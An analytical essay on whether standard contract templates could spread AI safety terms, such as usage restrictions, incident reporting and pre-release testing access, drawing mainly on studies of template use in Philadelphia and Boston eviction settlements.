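# Can standard contract templates carry safety commitments in AI deployment contracts?

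## What contract templates are and which AI safety terms they might carry

A contract template is a text that people reuse from one deal to the next, changing only details such as names, dates and sums. Leases, insurance policies and software licenses mostly start from templates, as do many of the long agreements between large companies. A contract can therefore contain a term only because it was in the template that one party started from. Such wording tends to survive after the reasons for it have changed, a tendency called stickiness.

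Companies that build AI models use contracts to sell access to their models, make promises to buyers about them, and let outside bodies test them. Some of these contracts contain safety terms, which are promises meant to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. A customer might promise not to use a model for certain purposes, or a developer might promise to report failures. Ordinary template wording spreads and lasts because people copy it from one contract to the next. The question is whether safety terms could spread and last in the same way, so that nobody has to argue for them again in every deal.

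### How a contract is put together

The drafter is the party, or that party's lawyer, who supplies the first draft. Drafters rarely write a contract from scratch. *Is There a First-Drafter Advantage in M&A?* (de Fontenay and Badawi, 2019) describes how drafting works in company takeovers. Lawyers choose the best earlier agreement to start from, then decide how much to change its terms in their own client's favor. The other side sends back comments, the lawyers argue over the marked-up text, and the parties sign the result.

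How much writing the first draft helps seems to depend on the term. In large takeovers of US public companies, de Fontenay and Badawi found that buyers and sellers wrote the first draft about equally often. Drafting first brought little or no advantage on terms with an obvious money value, such as the fee for breaking off the deal. It was associated with better results on complex terms that the lawyers settled among themselves, such as the clause defining a "material adverse change" in the target's business. However, a party strong enough to insist on drafting might have got better terms anyway. A promise to report AI failures looks much more like these complex terms than like terms with an obvious money value.

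Much of the text that passes through this process is old. *The Form Knows Best* (Chowdhury, Chudkowski and Gulati, 2025) draws on more than 170 interviews with senior lawyers who work on takeovers, government bonds and loans to heavily indebted companies. It concludes that drafters inherit many provisions from earlier forms and keep them under pressure to get deals done. The drafting specialist Ken Adams, replying in Adams Drafting's *The Form Is Copy-and-Pasted, and So Is Everything Else*, notes that the interviews came from research on provisions scholars already considered problematic, so they may make the inheritance look more mindless than it is across a whole contract. The lawyer Glenn West argues, in a response reproduced in Credit Slips' *The Form Knows Best (Does it Really?)* (2025), that bad wording in takeover contracts often survives because negotiators need to minimize their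 comments on the other side's draft, not because they revere the form.

Adams also objects to the article on the grounds that drafters work by copy-and-paste, taking pieces from earlier contracts and templates largely on faith, and that a standard form is only one of their sources. This matters for how safety terms spread. A new safety clause has to get into the standard form if whole forms persist, but if drafters copy piece by piece, a single well-known clause can spread on its own, although it may be copied without the definitions it depends on.

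Even terms that parties fight over tend to start from earlier deals. In *Precedent Terms*, Buccola and Hoffman give the example of a cap in corporate loans on how much more interest a borrower may pay on later debt than on the present loan. Lenders know that a cap of 0.75 percentage points exposes them to more risk than a cap of 0.25, but nobody can say what the difference is worth. The two sides can't trade the term against the price, so they argue about what recent contracts contained, and whoever wants to depart from those contracts has to justify it. The difference between 24 and 72 hours' notice of an AI failure would be about as hard to price.

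A clause library is a published set of model clauses that drafters can copy into their contracts. For example, a lawyer can take a confidentiality clause from Practical Law, a commercial collection that the University of San Diego's *Contract Drafting Fall 2026* (2026) recommends to law students. Copying is usually optional, but a public body can order its staff to do it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US federal government, publishes numbered clauses. An early draft of its AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came with an instruction that contracting officers "must insert the clause" in contracts for AI.

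A contract of adhesion is a standard contract written by one side that the other can accept or refuse but not change. Thomson Reuters' *Contract of adhesion* lists insurance, leases and mortgages as common examples. A driver who wants car insurance, for instance, accepts the insurer's policy as written or looks elsewhere. Templates are often used this way, but they can also be negotiated, as when two well-staffed law firms start from a template and rewrite half of it.

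Two devices can bind parties to terms beyond those in the document they sign. Incorporation by reference makes a separate document part of a contract by naming it instead of copying it. For example, one line in a lease can bind the tenant to the building rules. A flow-down clause requires a party to impose the same terms on its own customers or suppliers. A builder who has promised the owner to follow a site safety plan, for instance, may have to put the same promise into the electrician's contract. Flow-down clauses are common in construction. Designing Buildings' *Flow-down term* cites a British government standard that defines them only for subcontractors. AIA Contract Documents, which publishes standard building contracts, advises subcontractors to get a copy of the upstream contract whose terms they are taking on. In AI, terms often also have to pass in the other direction, from the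 developer toward the people who use the product.

### Three kinds of AI contract

Most businesses that build on an AI model do so through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the developer's model. API terms are the contract for that access. The developer drafts them, and the business customer accepts them, often without signing anything. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, first use of the service counts as acceptance. The people who use the customer's product are not parties to the contract. A customer with enough bargaining power may get a signed amendment, but the rest must accept the terms as written, which makes these contracts of adhesion. The typical safety term restricts the customer rather than the developer that drafted it. It normally sits in a usage policy, the developer's list of permitted and forbidden uses, which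 the API terms incorporate by reference.

An incident-reporting clause requires one party to notify another of specified AI failures or harms within a set time. It is usually part of a larger purchase contract between a supplier and the buyer of an AI system, such as a hospital, bank or government agency. Either side may draft the contract, and it matters a great deal which one does. A drafter-burdening term is one that burdens the party whose template contains it. A promise to report the supplier's failures is such a term in the supplier's template but not in the buyer's, because the supplier must do the reporting.

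The GSA wrote its AI clause as a buyer. According to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the final version, effective October 19, 2026, gives a contractor 72 hours to notify the government of a material violation of the clause. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) describes another duty, to report within seven calendar days a material change that decreases a model's safety guardrails. Both duties are close to incident reporting, but neither would cover harm that a model caused without a breach of the contract or a change to the model.

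In a model-access agreement, a developer lets an outside body test a model. The tester may be a private research group or a government body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute or the US Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The US center's staff were recently asked to report informally to the White House as well, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A safety term in such an agreement might give the testers two weeks with a model before its release, or the right to publish what they find. These terms burden the developer, so it matters who writes the first draft, but outsiders can seldom tell who did. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that the US government finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House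 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House had not released it.

Access also depends on politics, which contract clauses cannot control. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, but reversed that request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

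### Three senses of persistence

A term can persist from one deal to the next, when a clause from one customer's contract is reused in another's. It can persist down a chain, from a developer to a software company to that company's users, or from a buyer to a supplier and the supplier's subcontractors. It can also persist over time, surviving each revision of the document that contains it. A term can persist in one of these ways but not the others more easily than one might expect.

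Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts*, an entry in a database of contract wording, shows the same passage in three software agreements. In it, the software company's customers agree to the "most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. Anthropic can revise those terms on 30 days' notice, so the passage locks in almost none of the terms that existed when the customers signed. Anthropic could add a safety restriction for all of them at once, or remove one just as quickly.

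When drafters copy wording into the contract itself, by contrast, the contract stays the same even if the source changes. The GSA's AI clause changed considerably in 2026 before it was final. The March version covered AI contracts in general. The June version, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), covered only language models that process government data and divided suppliers into four roles, each with its own flow-down clause. The four roles were gone by October, and Will reports that the flow-down duty now follows the government's data. A formal rulemaking may change the text again, but contracts signed in the meantime will keep the October wording unless somebody amends them. Template drift is this gradual divergence between copies and their source, in wording or in meaning.

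### Inclusion, fidelity and effect

Finding a safety term in many contracts does not settle whether copying has carried it successfully. Three tests are necessary. Inclusion asks whether the clause is in the contract, fidelity whether its wording and meaning are intact, and effect whether it changes what the parties do. Take an invented clause:

> Supplier shall notify Customer within 72 hours of confirming a Serious AI Incident.

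Suppose a supplier's lawyer copies this clause into two hundred contracts, along with a sound definition of "Serious AI Incident." The clause passes on inclusion and fidelity. But nobody at the supplier is responsible for confirming incidents. Complaints go to support staff who have never seen the contract, so no one confirms an incident and the 72 hours never start. The supplier has arguably broken no promise, but the clause fails on effect because the customers hear nothing. If the lawyer had left out the definition, the clause would also have failed on fidelity, because the parties could not say which failures count.

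The tests also require different evidence. A text search can establish inclusion across thousands of documents in an afternoon. Checking fidelity takes closer reading, because a change to a definition thirty pages away can make a clause meaningless without altering its wording. Judging effect requires some idea of what the parties would have done without the clause, which can't be learned from contract text.

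### Why eviction settlements are a place to look

AI contracts are hard to study because they are recent and, although standard API terms are on the web, negotiated deals and access agreements are often private. Eviction settlements are easier to study. When a landlord sues to remove a tenant, the case often ends in a settlement, a contract in which the tenant may promise to pay off the debt on a schedule or to leave by a certain date. Summers and Steil note in *Pathways to Eviction* that the landlord's lawyer commonly drafts the agreement, the tenant signs it and the court approves it. It then goes into a court file, where researchers can read it alongside thousands of others written for the same purpose.

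Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *How Eviction Court Governs*, analyzed 755,004 Philadelphia case records filed from 1969 through 2022, of which 220,622 contain the text of an agreement. They could identify the attorney for 84,099 of those texts, and found that the wording depends far more on the template than on the attorney. Summers (2026), in *Settlements of Adhesion*, coded over a thousand settlements by hand, watched negotiations in courthouse hallways, and interviewed people, so that study can offer evidence on how the terms got into the agreements.

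The comparison with AI is weak in one important way. The landlord's side usually drafts an eviction settlement, and the harsh terms fall on the tenant, who seldom has a lawyer. A template can be expected to keep terms that suit its owner. But a developer's promise to report its own failures would have to stay in a template whose owner has reasons to delete it.

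## What the Philadelphia eviction study measured

Philadelphia's landlord-tenant court calls an eviction settlement a judgment by agreement. The parties settle the terms and the court enters them as its judgment. According to Philadelphia Municipal Court's *Landlord-Tenant Hearings*, the two sides meet and negotiate if one of them has a lawyer. If neither does, a court mediator helps them draft the agreement. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Eviction Court Outcomes in Philadelphia Differ by Type of Landlord* reports that 36% of cases end in a default judgment, which the landlord wins because the tenant doesn't appear. Dowdall and Weidig's *Resolving Landlord-Tenant Disputes* reports that nearly half of the cases tenants contest end in a judgment by agreement.

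In their May 2026 paper, Papamichalis and Ruane asked whether lawyers write these agreements case by case or build them from reusable forms. Only 29% of the court records in the study contain the text of an agreement. Many of those texts lack a usable attorney name, so the comparison between attorneys and templates uses only 38% of them. It probably leaves out most agreements that mediators helped to draft, since those cases have no lawyer to name. The texts become plentiful in 1976, and usable attorney names start in 1988.

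### From court records to a strictness score

The researchers first identified which agreements came from the same template. They joined the parts of each record that hold the agreement and the court's order, then normalized the text. Normalizing removes differences that don't matter for the purpose at hand, such as capital letters and spacing, and sometimes names, dates and sums. If dates and sums are removed too, "Tenant shall pay $400 by March 3" and "TENANT SHALL PAY $650 BY JUNE 10" become the same sentence. The researchers then grouped the normalized texts and gave each group a template ID.

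The paper covers all this in a few lines and does not specify what was stripped out or how closely two texts had to match. Both choices matter a lot. If the sums stayed in, two copies of one form with different sums would count as two templates. If the matching was loose, a form with a waiver and a nearly identical form without one might count as the same template.

Next came the clauses. The authors found them by pattern matching, in which software searches each text for characteristic wording. They looked for five types:

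- deadlines, which appeared in 26.3% of agreements
- payment plans (15.1%)
- promises to move out (13.9%)
- lockout triggers, which let the landlord go ahead with the eviction if the tenant breaks the agreement (9.6%)
- waivers, in which the tenant gives up a right (5.3%)

An agreement's strictness score is the number of these types it contains, from 0 to 5. The average score was 0.742.

The score is crude because a payment plan adds as much to it as a waiver does, although the payment plan may be what the tenant came to court for. The arithmetic is also slightly off. The average of an index that adds up five yes-or-no items must equal the sum of the five rates, but the rates sum to 0.70 and the reported average is 0.742. The paper does not explain the difference.

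As a check, the study includes a second index of the same five items, with weights chosen by a statistical procedure called principal component analysis. The two indexes correlate at 0.72, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the second index captures only 31% of the variation in the five items, and it would capture about 20% if the items were unrelated. The clauses are only loosely related, so it isn't clear that they measure a single underlying strictness. The check also doesn't show whether the software found the clauses that a careful reader would have found. For instance, a search for the word "waive" would also pick up a landlord waiving late fees.

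### How much a template explains

To compare templates with attorneys, Papamichalis and Ruane used eta squared (η²), which is the share of all variation that lies between groups rather than within them:

> η² = variation between groups ÷ total variation

Total variation is the sum, over all agreements, of the squared distance between each agreement's score and the overall average. Variation between groups is what that sum would be if every agreement had the average score of its group. Variation between groups divided by total variation runs from 0, when all the groups have the same average, to 1, when all the agreements within each group have the same score.

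Suppose a court has eight agreements, of which four contain a waiver. Two attorneys handled four agreements each, and they used two templates:

| | Template A (waiver) | Template B (no waiver) |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney 1 | 3 agreements | 1 agreement |
| Attorney 2 | 1 agreement | 3 agreements |

An agreement scores 1 if it has a waiver and 0 if it doesn't. The overall average is 0.5 and each of the eight agreements lies 0.5 away from it, so total variation is 8 × 0.5² = 2. The template averages are 1 and 0, which also lie 0.5 from the overall average, so variation between templates is also 2. η² is therefore 2/2 = 1.0, which means the template fully predicts whether an agreement has a waiver.

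The attorney averages are 0.75 and 0.25. Each is 0.25 from the overall average, so variation between attorneys is 8 × 0.0625 = 0.5, and η² is 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25. Knowing the attorney helps you a little in guessing whether an agreement has the waiver, but it adds nothing if you already know the template, because every agreement on Template A has the waiver and none on Template B does.

The real calculation also removes variation that other factors, such as the date, already explain, but the logic is the same. For strictness, the figure was 0.909 for template and 0.156 for attorney. For waivers, the gap was narrower, at 0.879 against 0.492. When attorneys were compared only across agreements with the same template, the attorney figure fell to roughly 0.003 to 0.005. The study's conclusion that templates matter far more than attorneys rests on these figures.

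Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure Organizes Eviction*, had reported an earlier set of these figures in the first version of that paper, in April. (A shorter version leaves the template analysis to the May paper.) The two sets compare as follows:

| | Attorney, April | Attorney, May | Template, April | Template, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness score | 0.170 | 0.156 | 0.932 | 0.909 |
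| Waiver | 0.367 | 0.492 | 0.897 | 0.879 |
| Lockout trigger | 0.303 | 0.337 | 0.930 | 0.900 |
| Payment plan | 0.135 | 0.144 | 0.956 | 0.971 |
| Move-out | 0.069 | 0.116 | 0.916 | 0.977 |
| Deadline | not given | 0.186 | not given | 0.961 |
| "Time is of the essence" | not given | 0.735 | not given | 0.882 |

Some of these changes are large. The attorney figure for waivers rose by a third in a month, and the one for move-out promises rose by two thirds. Neither paper explains the difference, but both report the same number of texts and the same clause rates, so it presumably comes from data cleaning, text grouping or adjustments. Template ranks above attorney on every line in both months, so the ranking looks solid, but relying on the exact figures would be unwise.

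The last line of the table differs from the others. Whether an agreement had a "time is of the essence" clause, which makes any lateness a serious breach, depended almost as much on the attorney as on the template.

### Why a high template score was partly built in

Comparing templates and attorneys this way is a problem because the template IDs and the clause indicators both come from the text of the agreement. If two agreements have nearly the same wording, software that searches for a waiver will find it in both or in neither. The study therefore grouped documents by their wording and then found that the groups differed in wording.

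If the researchers had grouped only texts that were identical after normalizing, and searched those same normalized texts for clauses, η² would have been exactly 1 before any adjustment. The reported figures of 0.88 to 0.98 suggest that the matching was somewhat looser, or that the adjustment for other factors lowered them. Either way, a score of about 0.9 is unsurprising. Grouping by attorney has no such built-in advantage, because attorneys' names come from a separate part of the record.

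A second problem is that a template used only once gets a perfect score. If each of the eight agreements had its own wording, and so its own template ID, each group's average would be the score of its only member. Nothing would vary within any group, so η² would be 1.0 even though nobody had copied anything.

Sorting agreements into many small groups raises η² even when the grouping is meaningless. If you sort n agreements at random into k groups, the expected η² is (k − 1) ÷ (n − 1). For the eight agreements sorted into four random pairs, that is 3/7, or about 0.43. To judge the Philadelphia scores, we therefore need to know how many templates there were and how many appeared only once. Neither paper gives these numbers, even in its appendix.

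It is possible to work out how much they would matter. A standard correction for the number of groups is 1 − (1 − η²)(n − 1) ÷ (n − k). Applied to the strictness score of 0.909, with 84,099 texts, it gives:

| Number of templates | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.91 |
| 20,000 | 0.88 |
| 40,000 | 0.83 |
| 60,000 | 0.68 |
| 76,000 | 0.06 |

Templates that appeared only once would have to make up the great majority before they alone could eliminate the result. The overlap between template IDs and clause indicators is a more serious concern, because this correction does not address it.

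Papamichalis and Ruane also tested whether particular pairs of opposing attorneys have their own style of agreement. They had only 121 texts with a known attorney on each side, spread over 106 pairs, and 89% of the pairs appeared once. To guard against a misleadingly high score, they fitted their model to some of the texts and checked how well it predicted the strictness of the rest. The model explained 0.892 of the variation in strictness in the texts it was fitted to, but scored −0.908 on the texts held back. That negative score means its squared errors were nearly twice as large as those from guessing the average every time. When they dropped the pairs with a single text, the score on the fitted texts fell to 0.106.

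In their April paper, Papamichalis and Ruane were right to discard the pair result, which scored 0.892 but failed on held-back texts. A model based only on the judge also failed on those texts, scoring −0.853, so perhaps no model could have passed with so few of them. They report no such test for templates, which scored about the same, at 0.909. The template result is less weak, though, because its analysis had almost 700 times as many texts.

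Holding back data would not be enough to test the templates. If a held-back agreement is assigned to a template because its whole text matches, the software will find the same clauses in it. A better test would group the agreements by their wording without the waiver clause, then check whether an agreement's group predicts whether it contains the waiver. If it did, that would be good evidence that waivers are copied along with the rest of the form. The data and code are public, so someone could run this test and also count the templates.

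### How much copying the records show directly

Some of the evidence for copying doesn't depend on η². Of the 57,986 agreements with a deadline, 3.3% (about 1,900) use the most common template. It is hard to believe that 1,900 separate negotiations arrived at the same wording.

After that the numbers drop quickly. The commonest template with a payment plan covers about 100 agreements, and the commonest with a waiver about 60. The May paper also gives the share of each clause type that the five commonest templates cover together:

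| Clause type | Agreements with the clause | Share in the five commonest templates |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 57,986 | 7.4% |
| Move-out | 30,601 | 3.4% |
| Waiver | 11,750 | 2.1% |
| Lockout trigger | 21,284 | 1.4% |
| Payment plan | 33,378 | 1.2% |

The top five payment-plan templates average about 80 agreements each, and no other covers more than the smallest of those five. Covering 33,378 agreements therefore takes at least 400 or so payment-plan templates, and there could be many thousands.

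Papamichalis and Ruane describe this as a menu of many forms rather than a single standard document, which seems right. Their claim that settlement text is "highly standardized" is harder to reconcile with another of their findings. Among cases where the same landlord, attorney and property came up repeatedly, with at least five agreement texts between them, only about 10% looked clearly scripted. The two findings may be compatible, since an agreement can follow a familiar form and still differ enough in wording to count as a new template, but the paper doesn't address the discrepancy.

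The number of different forms in use matters more for spreading a new clause than the η² scores do. Rewriting the five most common payment-plan forms in Philadelphia would have changed only about one in eighty of the agreements that contain a payment plan. A safety clause in a similar market would need hundreds of separate adoptions, unless many of the forms shared a source. This estimate doesn't apply to markets where a few companies draft nearly all the contracts.

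### Attorneys, landlords and tenants

Attorneys choose templates and often write them, although the May paper treats templates and attorneys as competing explanations for the wording. A single attorney produced 99.7% of the agreements that used the most common deadline template, and a single attorney produced 98.6% of those that used the most common lockout template. If the first attorney had rewritten the deadline template, the change could have reached hundreds of later agreements.

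Holding the template fixed hides the influence attorneys have through their choice of form. In the example with eight agreements, Attorney 1 influenced waivers only by using the waiver form three times out of four, and a comparison within one template leaves that choice out. Edits can be hidden in the same way. If an attorney adds a waiver to a form, the edited text may well count as a new template, so the attorney's decision shows up as a difference between templates. The drop to about 0.003 is therefore compatible with attorneys deciding nearly everything, as long as they do so when they pick or revise a form.

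Other templates were less tied to one attorney. The leading attorney accounted for about half of the agreements on the most common move-out and payment-plan templates, and for 60% on the most common waiver template. Either attorneys picked up this wording from one another, or they got it from a common source, such as the court. Shared wording of this kind is closer to how a clause library would have to work than one lawyer reusing a file, although the papers do not trace how the wording spread.

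The study also did not test whether the identity of the landlord or tenant explained the wording. Large landlords tend to use one lawyer. In Papamichalis and Ruane's April paper, landlords with more than 100 cases sent 78% of them, on average, to a single attorney. What looks like an attorney's template might therefore be a big client's house form. But the ten busiest attorneys handled 82% of the cases in which landlords had lawyers, while the ten busiest landlords accounted for about 15% of cases, so the leading attorneys must have served many clients.

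One result in the April paper helps to separate the two. The paper tracks landlords who switched to a specialist attorney, defined as one in the top tenth by caseload the year before. After the switch, the same landlord's agreements were 8.8 percentage points less likely to contain lockout triggers. Among agreements for the same landlord at the same property, the drop was almost the same, at 8.3 points. Because the wording changed while the landlord stayed the same, the result suggests that attorneys bring their own forms.

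This is stronger evidence than the η² scores because it isn't circular, but landlords may have switched attorneys at a time when their cases were also changing. The overall strictness score also did not reliably change under the main definition of a specialist, though it fell under two narrower ones. In Boston, Summers also found that the landlord's law firm was what mattered.

Tenants' lawyers also made a difference. When Papamichalis and Ruane compared agreements that the same landlord made in the same month, the identity of the tenant's attorney explained about 5% of the variation in strictness and 4% of the variation in both move-out promises and lockout triggers. With a different set of controls, the strictness figure was 2.4%. The evidence for waivers and payment plans was weaker. These figures are small compared with 0.909, but they are free of the overlap that inflates the template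 scores, and statistical tests indicate that they are unlikely to be due to chance. Tenants' lawyers seem able to change template wording a little, but only 26,259 cases, or 3.5% of the total, name an attorney on both sides.

The April paper tested whether agreements were stricter before some judges than others, and found no reliable difference after adjusting for the date. Because the court has to approve every agreement, judges might be expected to act as a check on harsh forms, but if Philadelphia's judges did so, they did it about equally.

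Papamichalis and Ruane do not claim that templates cause anything. Nobody assigned forms to cases at random, and an attorney might use one form for tenants who owe a month's rent and a harsher one for tenants who owe six. The harsher clauses would then result from the debt, even if the template predicted them perfectly. They are similarly careful about the consequences of stricter wording, which was not associated with more evictions in their data.

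The template scores also pool agreements from several decades without following any form through time, so they can show that many agreements share wording but not that the wording is sticky. Showing stickiness would require picking a form that contained a clause for a known reason, finding when that reason disappeared, and checking whether later agreements still had the clause.

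## Who controls the template: eviction settlements in Boston

Summers sorted Boston eviction settlements by the landlord's law firm instead of by their wording, which avoids the overlap that inflated the Philadelphia template scores.

Summers reviewed the 5,368 eviction cases that landlords filed in the Boston Housing Court in 2019 and selected those in which the landlord claimed unpaid rent, had a lawyer and reached a settlement. Summers coded the resulting 1,577 settlements by hand on more than thirty points, spent 23 hours listening to negotiations in the courthouse hallways, and interviewed five landlords' attorneys and some tenants. The article gives the number of tenants as two dozen in its introduction and sixteen in its methods section, but the discrepancy matters little because the main results come from the documents.

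Boston is a good place to look for bargaining because Massachusetts law lets tenants offset unpaid rent with claims against the landlord, for example over disrepair. A tenant whose claims are worth more than the debt keeps the home. Some of these claims are worth at least three months' rent. Where Summers could measure the debt in months of rent, about a quarter of tenants owed less than two months, so one successful claim of this kind could have won the case. If such tenants still signed standard terms, they did so even though the law gave them something to bargain with.

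### How a civil probation agreement works

Most of the settlements were what Summers (2023), in *Civil Probation*, called civil probation agreements, by analogy with probation in criminal law. They work as follows:

1. The court enters judgment for the landlord, which entitles the landlord to take back the home.
2. The court holds off the eviction for a set period, on condition that the tenant keeps to a list of terms.
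3. If the tenant keeps to them until the period ends, the tenancy resumes.
4. If the landlord alleges a breach, a judge can order the eviction after a hearing on the landlord's motion. The tenant has no right to a jury, or to see the landlord's evidence beforehand.

In *How Civil Probation is Rewriting Eviction Law*, Summers describes a family that owes $800. They agree to repay $100 a month for eight months, pay their current rent by the fifth of each month, and obey every term of the lease. The agreement lasts for a year after the final repayment. After the family has paid everything, the landlord alleges that someone who isn't on the lease is living with them. Under the agreement, they can lose their home after one hearing, whereas in an ordinary eviction case they could demand a jury trial and stay in the home during an appeal.

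Something similar happened to a family in East Boston in 2017. Their landlord sued over $676 in rent, which they had repaid by the first court date, but they signed a civil probation agreement anyway. In November they also agreed to hand in missing lease paperwork for some members of the household. The landlord then alleged that the paperwork was incomplete, and a judge evicted them.

For the 2023 study, Summers drew a random sample of nearly 1,000 Boston eviction cases from 2013 to 2017. Civil probation agreements made up 65% of the settlements, and 37% of all cases ended in one. Half of the agreements lasted longer than 381 days. Landlords requested eviction under a third of the agreements, and judges granted 96% of the requests they decided. More than a quarter of the requests concerned something unrelated to the original case.

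These clauses clearly affected what happened to people. But the landlord wanted to enforce them, could often see a breach, and already had a judgment. A customer with an AI developer's promise to report failures would usually have none of these advantages.

### One form for each firm

Twelve law firms handled 75% of the 2019 settlements. Ten were small private firms. The other two, which Summers counts as firms, were the Boston Housing Authority's legal department and the in-house lawyers of a large corporate landlord. Nine in ten of the twelve firms' settlements were civil probation agreements. The main analysis covers the 1,008 of these that tenants signed without a lawyer.

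The landlord's side almost always wrote the agreement before the parties met. Nearly all the agreements were typed, although the courthouse has no printer for the parties to use. The parties most often signed on the first court date, and the landlords' attorneys told Summers that they rarely spoke to tenants before then. They readily acknowledged bringing agreements with them. Each firm had its own form, with between 10 and 16 typed terms.

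Summers checked five terms in every agreement. The last column of this table counts the agreements that departed from their firm's usual practice:

| Term | Firms that normally included it | Firms that normally left it out | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant must obey the whole lease | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Tenant must report income on time | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Tenant must pay in a specific way, such as by money order | 7 | 5 | 1 |
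| Tenant gives up the right to ask for a delay of the eviction | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Tenant gives up all claims against the landlord | 11 | 1 | 1 |

That is six departures in 5,040 checks, or 99.9% conformity. The busiest firm, with 245 of the 1,008 agreements, was the only one that didn't ask tenants to give up their claims. So about a quarter of the tenants kept their claims because of the firm their landlord had hired.

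When η², the measure from the Philadelphia study, is calculated from these figures, the law firm accounts for 98% to 100% of the variation in each of the five terms. Sorting the 1,008 agreements into twelve groups at random would account for about 1%, so grouping alone explains almost none of the result.

Tenants rarely changed the forms. Only 2.5% of the agreements had a typed term changed by hand to favor the tenant, and 0.9% (about nine of 1,008) had an extra handwritten term in the tenant's favor. Nearly all of these extra terms required the landlord to inspect the home or make repairs. They are the closest thing in the study to terms that burden the drafter.

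Of the agreements, 14.8% had handwritten additions, most of them in the landlord's favor, such as a duty to pay legal fees or attend financial counseling. The article's introduction therefore goes too far when it says that over 96% of agreements did not deviate from the form at all. That figure fits only if changes that helped the tenant are the only ones counted as deviations.

The money terms were nearly as one-sided. Only one agreement reduced the rent owed because of the tenant's claims, and 93% made the tenant pay court costs. One firm never charged these costs and another charged them in about 80% of its agreements, so court costs may have been slightly more negotiable than the printed terms.

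The repayment schedule was the one term the parties regularly negotiated. Attorneys asked tenants what they could afford, the two sides traded figures, and the attorney worked out how many months repayment would take. "You can do the terms you want," one attorney told a tenant, meaning only the schedule. All five attorneys Summers interviewed described the schedule as a joint decision. About 7% of tenants owed nothing by the time they settled, so they had no schedule to negotiate.

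Summers calls these agreements settlements of adhesion, after contracts of adhesion, but acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. A driver can't get an insurer to rewrite its policy, but a landlord's attorney can change an eviction settlement and occasionally does. Tenants also usually heard the terms, because the attorneys went through the agreement with them almost line by line, and court staff reviewed it again with tenants who had no lawyer. Some tenants may not have understood the agreement, but failure to read it doesn't by itself explain why the terms stayed fixed.

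### Why attorneys seemed to matter less in Philadelphia

In Philadelphia, the attorney's identity accounted for only about half of the variation in waivers and 16% of the variation in strictness. Much of the gap between these figures and Summers's results probably comes from what each study compared. Summers looked at one type of agreement, in one year, at twelve busy firms. The Philadelphia figures cover more than thirty years, in which an attorney might have revised a form many times, and they combine move-out agreements with payment plans. An attorney who used one form for departing tenants and another for those staying would look inconsistent, even if neither form ever changed. Still, Papamichalis and Ruane found that attorneys varied widely in how much they relied on a single form.

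The clauses also differed. Whether an agreement includes a payment plan depends largely on the case, while a waiver is more likely to be part of the form. This would fit the higher attorney figure for waivers in Philadelphia.

Some of Philadelphia's many templates may also be a single printed form with different additions, like the handwritten ones in Boston.

The two cities would probably look more alike if someone ran the same analysis on both. Boston is the more encouraging case for anyone who wants to spread a clause, because rewriting twelve documents there would have changed about three quarters of the settlements in the study. However, Summers's data cover a single year, so they can't show whether a clause stays in use after the reason for it is gone.

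### What changed when tenants had lawyers

The twelve firms also signed 33 civil probation agreements with tenants who had lawyers. An appendix to Summers's article compares them with the rest:

| | Tenants without lawyers | Tenants with lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of typed terms as the firm's other agreements | 99.6% | 62% |
| Handwritten change in the tenant's favor | 2.5% | 13.8% |
| Handwritten addition in the tenant's favor | 0.9% | 13.8% |
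| Conformity on the five terms | 99.9% | 93.3% |
| Rent reduced because of the tenant's claims | 0.1% | 0% |
| Tenant pays court costs | 93.1% | 81.8% |

Some of these percentages can't come from 33 agreements. For example, 13.8% is 4 out of 29 and 62% is 18 out of 29, so four agreements seem to be missing from the first three rows. Summers also presents the comparison as purely descriptive, and tenants who found lawyers may have had stronger cases to begin with.

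Even at face value, the comparison is mixed. When both sides had lawyers, their agreements departed from the forms much more often, but they still followed the firm's usual practice on the five terms 93% of the time, and none reduced the rent owed. Summers describes the represented tenants' settlements as substantially different. That description fits the number of terms better than their content.

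Other research that Summers cites is better evidence that lawyers help. In a randomized trial in Massachusetts, James Greiner and colleagues found that the offer of a lawyer saved tenants about seven and a half months' rent. An earlier study by Summers in New York City found that tenants with good claims about the condition of their homes were at least nine times as likely to get a rent reduction in a settlement if they had a lawyer. Neither study examined whether the lawyers changed the landlords' standard forms.

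### Other explanations for the uniform terms

Summers's records suggest that the terms weren't uniform because the cases were alike, since every firm had a mix of cases. In 11% of cases the landlord had already won a default judgment, which weakened the tenant's position, and in 8% the tenant had filed an answer or demanded a jury, which strengthened it. The records can't show how many tenants had good claims. Summers assumes that many did, based on research into housing conditions and years of experience as a tenants' lawyer in Massachusetts. This assumption seems reasonable.

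Tenants might instead have bargained over the type of settlement, persuading landlords who wanted them out to accept civil probation. Summers can't rule this out, but never saw it happen. The attorneys said they kept move-out agreements for a small group of cases, usually with large debts. This fits the records, where the average debt was $5,905 in cases that ended in a move-out agreement and $2,766 in those that ended in civil probation. Even a tenant who won this argument would have signed the firm's printed form.

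A third possibility is that tenants accept harsh settlement terms in exchange for lower rent. Summers didn't have the rent data to test this, but it is hard to believe. A tenant signing a lease would have to know which law firm the landlord would hire for an eviction and what was in that firm's form. Until 2025, finding out meant going to the courthouse and asking for paper files. More than half of Boston's eviction cases also involve public or subsidized housing, where tenants' rent often depends on their income.

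### How the court changed the forms

Judges had more success than tenants in changing the forms. A landlord can use the fast eviction process only if a judge has signed the settlement as a court order, so a firm needs a form the court will accept. A few years ago, the Boston judges stopped approving civil probation agreements longer than two years because they worried about their caseload. One landlord's attorney told Summers that his firm's form had changed over time, partly because of which terms the court would accept.

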